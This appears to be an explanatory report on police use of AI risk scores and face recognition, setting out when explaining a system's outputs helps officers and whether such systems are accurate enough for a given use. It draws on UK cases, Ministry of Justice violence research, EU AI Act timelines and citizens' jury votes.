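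These models originally combined police records with data from the city council and other agencies, such as school absences and mental health concerns. The former head of the project says most of the highest-scoring children were already working with social workers. The force then wanted to score children across its whole area, but it could not agree on data sharing with the other councils, so it switched to only its own records.

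Council staff noticed the scores got worse. One complained that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Others said vulnerable children were missing from the lists. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023.

Nobody knows how often the models were wrong. Independent reviewers wanted to test them but could not find the source code or a list of the variables, so the evidence is mainly staff impressions. Staff knew about some children the models had missed but could not have known about all of them.

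Staff had received so little explanation that one felt uncomfortable using the scores. The former head of the project says his team never relied on the scores because it neither understood nor valued them. If so, the lack of explanation may have limited the damage, since a persuasive explanation of each score might have encouraged staff to trust a bad model. But a University of Bristol professor who leads research on the project believes the scores seriously affected some young people.

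### Which errors an explanation can help with

These systems failed in different ways, and explaining their outputs would help with only some of the failures.

| Type of error | Example | Could explaining the output help? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input or shortcut | Bristol's models lost the council's data | Yes, by revealing the fault |
| Information that nobody recorded | A burglar's plans for tonight | No |
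| False match | Thompson and his brother | Slightly, but identity papers are better |
| Missed case | Exploited children not on the list | No, because there is no alert to explain |
| Miscalculated accuracy | Most Serious Violence | Rarely, because this requires testing |

If each Bristol score had come with a list of the factors behind it, a social worker could have seen that school absences no longer counted and guessed which children the model would now miss. As with the debugging described earlier, someone would still have had to notice the omission and fix it.

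The person being scored may be best placed to spot a misleading input, if someone tells them about it. Wilding and Burgess describe John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol. A court convicted him of assault for hitting an officer in the face at a protest, although the officer conceded that it appeared accidental. A check for incorrect data would miss this conviction because the record is correct. Pegram could explain what happened, but he would first have to know that the conviction affected his score. The police initially refused to say how they were using his data, then eventually told him that he had a profile but no score.

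An explanation cannot supply information that a model lacks, even if it reveals the gap. West Midlands analysts tried to predict violence from reports of tension in local communities, but found no link that would support a reasonably accurate model. They dropped the project, and the ethics committee commended them for it. An explanation would not have helped, because the model's predictions would have been too inaccurate to be useful.

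By contrast, an officer can often discover a false match in minutes. Thompson's passport showed that he was not the man police wanted, regardless of why the software had confused him with his brother. Comparing the photographs is a weaker check, as Choudhury's arrest showed. A search of 19 million faces picks out the ones most similar to the suspect, so even a wrong match is likely to look somewhat like him. Looking for evidence that the software did not use is safer. Choudhury had been working at the time of the burglary, which officers could have tried to confirm before driving to his house.

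Missed cases can outnumber false alarms. According to Wilding and Burgess, Avon and Somerset's latest audit data indicate that the model in its Offender Management App identifies one in three people who go on to offend, and that one in four people it flags do not offend. At those rates, if 300 people offend, the model will correctly flag 100, wrongly flag about 33 and miss 200. Even a perfect explanation of every flag could expose only about 33 of the roughly 233 errors, because the people the model missed have no flag to explain.

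Forces can also misunderstand how many cases they are missing. In 2021 and 2022, police in South Yorkshire and the West Midlands used another model built by NDAS to find cases of modern slavery. NDAS told the ethics committee that the model's recall, meaning the share of real cases it found, was 60.6%, so it missed 39.4%. But NDAS also said that the model failed to identify 17% of cases. That is presumably a share of all the records tested, including those unrelated to slavery. Anyone who took it as the share of slavery cases missed would have underestimated the number missed by more than half.

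A general explanation of the system can help with missed cases, even though an explanation of an individual output cannot. If social workers know that a model uses only police records, they know to check other sources for children who have never had contact with the police. The force could also ask experienced staff to review a random sample of people the system did not flag.

### A readable model can be wrong just as often

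Some errors would remain even if the records were correct and everybody could see how the model worked. Scores for recidivism, or reoffending, are an example. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, studied 274,811 people with convictions in England and Wales. The study was research for the Ministry of Justice, not a test of a tool in use. The models used information available at the start of 2015 to predict who would be convicted of serious violence in the next nine years. In that time, 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were.

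The researchers compared three types of model. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An explainable boosting machine lets the effect of a factor such as age rise and fall, but it still adds up separate contributions that a person can inspect. XGBoost combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow.

Setchi and colleagues scored the models on how well they picked out the few people who became violent. For men, random guessing would score 0.045 and a perfect model would score 1. Logistic regression scored 0.137, the explainable boosting machine 0.139 and XGBoost 0.140. Choosing a model that people could read therefore barely reduced performance, and they recommend considering the explainable boosting machine for future risk assessments.

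But all three were a long way from 1. Among men the explainable boosting machine had not been trained on, only 18% of those it flagged went on to commit serious violence. The study reports that about 1 in 15 of its flags for women were right, but on new data the figure was 4.5%, or 1 in 22. The model's overall accuracy for men was 93.5%, lower than the 95.5% it would have achieved by flagging nobody.

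The West Midlands ethics committee had recommended reporting such results more clearly, by stating how many people out of a given number a model would flag, how many of those flags would be wrong and how many cases it would miss. The study's figures for the men used to develop the model imply that, out of 1,000 men, it would flag about 38, about 30 of them wrongly, and miss 37 others who became violent.

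The model might flag a man because of his age, previous violence and behaviour in prison. An officer could read exactly these reasons, and they might all be true, but the man would still probably not be convicted of serious violence in the next nine years. The model's precision of 18% is far below the 75% at which the invented persuasive explanation described earlier breaks even, so a convincing list of reasons could easily make officers' judgements worse.

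### Is violence too unpredictable for any model?

Setchi and colleagues argue that no model of this kind could reach perfect precision, because serious violence depends on how people react to situations they may never encounter. A file from January 2015 cannot include a fight outside a pub in 2021. If such events determine who becomes violent, neither a more powerful model nor a better explanation will make up for the missing information.

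The results fit this argument. Three quite different methods performed almost equally well, which suggests that they had extracted most of the useful information in the records. Adding data from two police forces did not significantly improve the predictions, although the forces had data on fewer than 9% of the people.

However, this evidence shows only the limits of these particular records. Setchi and colleagues recommend better data on circumstances that change over time, and more research into health and education data. The West Midlands committee similarly suspected that police data did not contain all the information needed to predict violence. Collecting more data could intrude further on people's lives, so a police force might reasonably decide that a better prediction was not worth the intrusion.

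The measured precision is also imperfect. Some people the model flagged may have committed violence without being convicted, and others may have avoided it because probation officers supervised them closely. Errors in the records can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that the legal scholars Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike warned that racially biased policing can affect crime data and the predictions based on them. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, a model can appear accurate partly because it has learned whom they catch.

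A score can be useful without predicting what any individual will do. Suppose a probation service has 100 places on a voluntary mentoring scheme for men. If it chose men at random from the study, it would reach four or five who would otherwise commit serious violence. If it chose from the men the model flagged, it would reach about 18. The other 82 or so would get an offer of help they could refuse.

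This reply is much weaker if the police use the same list to decide whom to watch or repeatedly stop. The 82 men would then be under suspicion for violence they were not going to commit, and an accurate explanation of their scores would do little to make up for that.

Without the model, staff would still have to decide whom to help or supervise, and they would make errors too. Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries suggesting that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than professional judgement alone. A model that is wrong about four in five of the men it flags may still be better than staff judgement, but a force can only find out by testing its staff on the same cases.

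## How can a police force decide whether an explainable system is fit for a given use?

A police force has to decide whether to use a system and, if it does, who should receive explanations. Lower accuracy weakens the case for using the system but gives the people it flags more reason to demand an explanation.

If a force's violence score is often wrong, that may be a reason to give explanations to the people it scores, but the explanations do not make the score acceptable to use. A force that confuses the two decisions might argue that they do. An explanation may help a man contest a wrong score, but he would have been better off if police had never acted on it.

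Officers and affected people also need different explanations. A force can keep persuasive text off an officer's screen and still tell a man stopped by mistake that software flagged him, how often such alerts are wrong, what the officer did to check and how to complain. The force can verify all of that without a heatmap. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that current explanation methods do not fully satisfy European law, especially on faithfulness and on stating how certain an explanation is. They focus on private companies, but it would suit police well to adopt their suggestion that an organisation may need to store an explanation together with the interpretation of the person who relied on it. A defence lawyer could then find out what the officer saw and how the officer interpreted it.

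The following five-step test for deciding whether to use a system combines the research and guidance discussed here, but it is not an official standard.

### Step 1: Name the use and the cost of each error

A police force can test whether a system is fit for a use only if the use is specific, such as "scanning shoppers for people wanted for violent offences, so that officers can ask anyone flagged for identification". "Face recognition" is too vague, because the same software might be fit for finding a missing child but unfit for finding shoplifters.

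The harm from an error depends on what officers do next. A false match can lead to a two-minute conversation or, as in Alvi Choudhury's case, 10 hours in a cell. A force can therefore make some systems acceptable by changing what officers do after an alert, without changing the software.

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation*, a guide for police worldwide, tells forces to identify the legal basis and a legitimate goal, then to check whether a less intrusive method would achieve that goal. Europol's *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), a policy for the agency's own analysts, similarly says that a model should be developed because it has proven able to serve a specific purpose, not because the technology is available. A force that later finds a second use for its system should repeat the test for that use.

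### Step 2: Measure accuracy in real conditions

According to INTERPOL and UNICRI, some face recognition systems are more than 99% accurate in ideal conditions but less than 80% accurate on poor images, such as side views. A force should therefore test a system on pictures from its own cameras.

A police force should first test the system on closed cases and take no action on the results. In an example about software that scans suspects' devices, the guide says that testing the system in the field would not by itself be a legitimate reason to intrude on people's privacy. One weakness of using closed cases is that police know the culprit only in cases they solved, which may have had the clearest pictures.

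The force should also report results separately for each ethnic group, sex and age group. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Europol's policy requires the agency to decide whether a model is "still fit for use" if it cannot measure the model's bias or reduce it to an acceptable level. A stricter rule seems better for tools that single people out, because nobody can show that a tool is accurate enough for everyone it affects without measuring its bias.

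Finally, staff should judge the same cases without the system, to show whether it improves on current practice.

### Step 3: Set a minimum that no explanation can offset

The force should set its minimum before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a favourite system to defend. The costs from the first step suggest a figure. Suppose that stopping the wrong person is *k* times as bad as missing a wanted one. Stopping everyone the system flags does more good than harm only if its precision is higher than

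*k* / (1 + *k*).

If a mistaken stop is three times as bad, the minimum precision is 75%, and if it is a third as bad, the minimum is 25%. The probation model has a precision of 18%, so using it is justified only if wrongly flagging a man is less than about 22% as bad as overlooking someone who becomes violent. That could be true if the men flagged are offered mentoring, but hardly if they are stopped repeatedly.

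A plausible reason for each output should not lower this minimum, because it does not make the outputs correct. The only exception should be an explanation that officers can check before anyone outside the force is affected. With the number-plate reader described earlier, for example, officers can discard the misreadings, so the force could apply its minimum to the cars they then stop. Nobody can check a violence score in this way, so the minimum has to apply to the score itself.

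Each group should have to meet the minimum separately. Otherwise good results for the majority could hide unacceptable results for a minority.

### Step 4: Compare officers with and without explanations

If the system passes, the force should run a trial with three groups of officers. One works without AI, one sees the system's output, and one sees the output with an explanation. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the system helps, and comparing the last two shows whether explaining it helps further. The force should count decisions separately for correct and incorrect advice.

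The trial should measure the quality of decisions rather than trust in the system. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend this for public-sector AI in general, because explanations may raise trust without improving decisions.

The hardest part of testing the system is finding enough errors. A system that is 95% accurate makes only 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If officers accept 70% of wrong advice without an explanation and 78% with one, a test with 50 errors per group would measure that 8-point difference with a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points, so the force could easily conclude that explanations are harmless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, it would need about 470 errors per group, which means more than 9,000 cases per group. Having ten officers judge the same 50 errors would give a better estimate for those 50 but would add no new kinds of error.

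An easier method is to include more errors than officers would normally see, then weight the results by the system's operational accuracy. Several of the medical experiments fixed the number of errors in a similar way. But officers who see an error every few minutes may become more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift.

### Step 5: Monitor and retest

After deployment, the force should keep checking a random sample of outputs, including cases the system did not flag. It should also retest the system after any change that could affect accuracy, such as a software update, a longer watchlist or a new camera site. For example, the Bristol exploitation models' scores got worse after the models lost the council's data.

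INTERPOL, UNICRI and Europol all call for regular monitoring, but monitoring achieves little unless somebody has the authority to stop the system. The force should decide beforehand which result would make it stop the system.

### A worked example

Suppose a force wants software that compares a picture of a suspect with a custody photograph and indicates to an officer whether both show the same person. In validation, the software classifies 85% of the pairs correctly. In a pilot, officers who see only its answer are right in 88% of the cases where the software is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. When officers also see an explanation, these figures become 91% and 22%.

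Explanations add *g* = 3 points when the software is right and subtract *h* = 8 points when it is wrong, so they break even at an accuracy of 8/11, or 73%. At 85% accuracy, they add 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 8 = 1.35 points on average, so the force buys them.

In operation, many pictures come from poor security cameras, and the system's accuracy falls to 65%. If officers respond as they did in the pilot, explanations now cause a net loss of 0.35 × 8 − 0.65 × 3 = 0.85 points. The table also includes officers working alone, who do slightly worse on the poorer pictures.

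| Correct decisions | Validation (software 85% accurate) | Operation (software 65% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 72% | 70% |
| With the software | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| With the software and explanations | 80.65% | 66.85% |

Removing the software would recover 3.15 points, compared with 0.85 from removing only the explanations. A force that checked only whether its explanations were working would remove them but keep the software, and so miss most of the possible gain.

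Measuring accuracy separately for each ethnic group could have revealed a problem earlier. Suppose the validation set contained 900 pairs from one group, on which the software was 88% accurate, and 100 pairs from another, on which it was 58% accurate, for an average of 85%. If officers react in the same way for both groups, explanations raise their accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points for the first group and lower it by about 1.6 for the second. If officers alone are right 72% of the time for both groups, the software lowers their accuracy to about 64% for the second group, even without explanations. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each group would have kept the software out of use.

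The break-even accuracy of 73% is also uncertain. If the pilot had 1,000 cases per group, only 150 in each group were errors, and the 95% confidence interval for *h* runs from about −2 to 18 points. Even if *g* were exactly 3 points, the break-even accuracy could be as high as 86%, which is above the software's accuracy in validation. The pilot therefore did not establish that the explanations were worth having.

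Monitoring would reveal the fall in accuracy fairly quickly. If 65 of the first 100 checked answers are correct, the force can be confident that accuracy is well below 85%. It would need about 200 checked answers, with 65% of them correct, to be confident that accuracy is below 73%.

### Choosing between a readable model and a more accurate one

A force can sometimes avoid post-hoc explanations by choosing a model that people can read directly. Whether such a model is less accurate depends on the task.

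A readable model may lose no accuracy on an easy task, and may not work at all on a very complex one. For tasks in between, Zocholl and colleagues say a force has to weigh the lower risk from understanding the model against the higher risk from its additional errors.

For records arranged in tables, readable models are often only slightly less accurate than unreadable ones, as in the Ministry of Justice research on serious violence. A force buying a risk score should therefore require the supplier to show that an unreadable model is substantially better than a readable one. For images and sound, INTERPOL and UNICRI say that only deep learning, which uses large neural networks, is accurate enough for real use.

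In the middle case, the force can estimate how many errors staff would have to correct for a readable model to match a more accurate opaque one. Suppose the readable model is 80% accurate and the opaque one is 84% accurate. Over 1,000 cases, the readable model makes 40 more errors, so reading it has to help staff correct at least 40 more errors than they introduce. If it leads them to reject 1% of the 800 correct outputs, they introduce 8 errors and have to catch at least 48 of the model's 200, or 24%. The trial in step 4 would show whether they catch that many.

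Besides accuracy, a police force can consider whether a score is readable. A defence expert can recalculate a readable score by hand, which may justify a small loss of accuracy when the score could affect someone's liberty. Explaining an opaque model also brings problems, including computing costs, licence fees and disputes over trade secrets.

A force could also run both types of model and show staff both results, as researchers have suggested for healthcare. Staff could then look more closely at cases where the models disagree, although two models trained on the same bad records may make the same mistake.

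### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but most of those for police systems do not apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which include many police tools. The table gives the dates for stand-alone systems.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | Applies from |
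|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 13 | Output that users can interpret | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must state | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | A clear explanation for people affected by certain high-risk decisions | Disputable |

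A system that falls under the Article 5 ban is illegal even if it is right 99% of the time and its explanations are perfect. But the word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, so police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban is also about individuals, so it generally doesn't cover maps of likely burglary locations.

Article 15 does not define an appropriate level of accuracy. Zocholl and colleagues note that neither the AI Act nor the EU's data protection law for police sets specific technical requirements for explanations. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish more detailed standards.

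The start date for Article 86 is uncertain. The postponement, as Mondaq describes it, covers only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that its original date of August 2026 still stands. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are in the postponed sections. The article also allows exceptions under other EU or national law, which could matter a great deal in a criminal investigation. Where it applies, it requires an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A force could give much of that account without explaining the model's calculations.

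The postponed duties may take even longer to apply to older systems. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported before the amendment passed that systems already on the market would not have to comply unless they were significantly modified. Those intended for public authorities, however, would have until 2030 to comply. A German member of the European Parliament called this a loophole. A police force that buys a system now should not assume that the supplier has met the Act's standards.

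In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute have published guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. It tells organisations to be transparent and accountable, and to consider the context and the effects on people. The College of Policing's limit on false alerts from live facial recognition comes closest to an accuracy figure, but meeting that limit does not guarantee that most alerts are correct.

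In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it and ensure human oversight. Its memorandum, M-25-21, sets no minimum accuracy and does not bind city or county police, whose rules vary from place to place. US law requires lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, but that requirement does not apply to police.

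INTERPOL and UNICRI tell police to verify that their systems are "highly accurate", have independent experts test them before purchase, and let people contest decisions. Their guidance is not binding, and its section on accuracy sets no minimum.

None of these rules sets a minimum overall accuracy or precision for police AI. That is defensible, because the right figure depends on what police do with the output, but it leaves each force to choose a figure and justify it publicly. The West Midlands ethics committee rejected the violence model partly because its developers had not done so.

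### What the public would choose

Two research projects asked members of the public to choose between accuracy and explanation, and they seem to give different answers for serious decisions.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing imaginary AI systems. The jurors then voted on which system to use in four scenarios. In the criminal justice one, they discussed how likely offenders were to reoffend.

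| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 votes | 5 votes | 31 votes |
| Kidney transplants | 1 vote | 2 votes | 33 votes |
| Recruitment | 7 votes | 20 votes | 9 votes |
| Criminal justice | 15 votes | 13 votes | 8 votes |

The fully explained system got the most votes for criminal justice, but not a majority. Of the 36 jurors, 21 preferred one of the more accurate systems, while 28 wanted at least a partial explanation. The partially explained system may therefore be the best compromise, although it came second.

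Jurors who wanted explanations said offenders could learn what to work on and officers could discuss the decision with them. One thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. But other jurors stressed the risk to the public if a system failed to identify people who would reoffend.

The difference between healthcare and criminal justice may partly reflect whom the jurors heard. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the criminal justice witnesses were experts rather than people assessed by a system. Hearing from someone who had been wrongly flagged might have made jurors care more about accuracy, explanations, or both.

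Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies. In the first study, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in each of 20 uses, even if it was accurate. Reviewing parole was among the highest rated, with a median of 5 out of 5. In another study, participants rated explanations as slightly less important for more accurate systems, but even at 90% accuracy the average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5.

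When participants had to trade explainability against accuracy, they tended to favour accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high. This seems to contradict the juries, but the trade-off studies covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance, hiring and airline seats, not policing. Participants also chose on a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable AI and a completely explainable one that was "not at all accurate", which few people would want for anything important. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that describing accuracy as making fewer mistakes may also have made it more attractive.

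The juries are more relevant to police use, although 36 people are too few to settle the matter. A force could hold its own jury and include people whom police have stopped by mistake. Jurors could help decide how bad each error is and what to tell the people affected, but the force would need to test whether an explanation improves its officers' decisions.

### Should police use such systems at all?

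Zocholl and colleagues argue that going without explanations is riskier than using and improving them, because AI outputs increasingly influence decisions, yet officers and the public often have no idea how the systems produced those outputs. They cite a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court that an AI suggestion can count as an automated decision if a person adds very little to it.

The paper's argument is strongest for developers and auditors, who may never find a shortcut if they do not look for one, and for people who want to challenge a decision. It is weaker for officers, since experiments show that explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. The paper does not measure either risk. It also compares explaining a system with leaving it unexplained, but the better choice for an inaccurate system may be to switch it off.

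That third option is central to the objection from Mehrotra and colleagues, who want researchers to reconsider explaining systems whose use is questionable. Their title quotes a participant who wrote that explanations would not help anyone to trust a fundamentally biased system. Their experiment is weak evidence for the concern, but the concern is reasonable because an explanation that makes a bad system more acceptable to officers could keep it in use for longer.

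They also recommend preserving officers' discretion to depart from the system's advice, and say that the retired officers in their study successfully combined that advice with their professional knowledge. But those officers chose the right area only about half the time. Discretion helps if officers can recognise the system's mistakes, and a force should test whether they can.

Some opponents reject predictive policing no matter how accurate it is. Amnesty International UK, for example, called for a ban in 2025. One of the retired officers in the Dutch study took a similar view, writing that "you cannot train a system to do policing".

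Part of this opposition concerns whether anyone can measure accuracy properly. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research on feedback loops, in which software repeatedly sends police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of how much crime there is. If two areas have equal crime but police spend twice as long in one, they will probably record more offences there, and a model trained on those records will rate that area as more dangerous. The next year's records will then seem to confirm the rating. A force can reduce this problem by testing predictions against evidence that depends less on patrols, such as surveys of victims. Without such evidence, it cannot complete step 2 and should not use the model.

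The other part is moral. People may believe that the state should not treat someone as a suspect for something they have not done, even if a model is usually right about who will do it. Neither better accuracy nor a better explanation answers that objection, so it belongs in step 1, where a force asks whether the use is legitimate. A supporter can reply that officers already act on hunches about who is dangerous, and that a model at least leaves a record that others can examine. That reply has some merit if the model replaces the hunches, but much less if officers add its list of suspects to their own.

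There is also a case for explaining a decision to the person affected, even if the explanation does not make officers more accurate. Pavlidis (2024), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, argues that accountability, fairness and effective supervision all require explainable AI. Many of the jurors wanted explanations so that offenders could understand and respond to what the police had decided. For this purpose, the explanation has to describe how the system actually reached its result. A convincing but false one would leave the person arguing against reasons that had nothing to do with their case.
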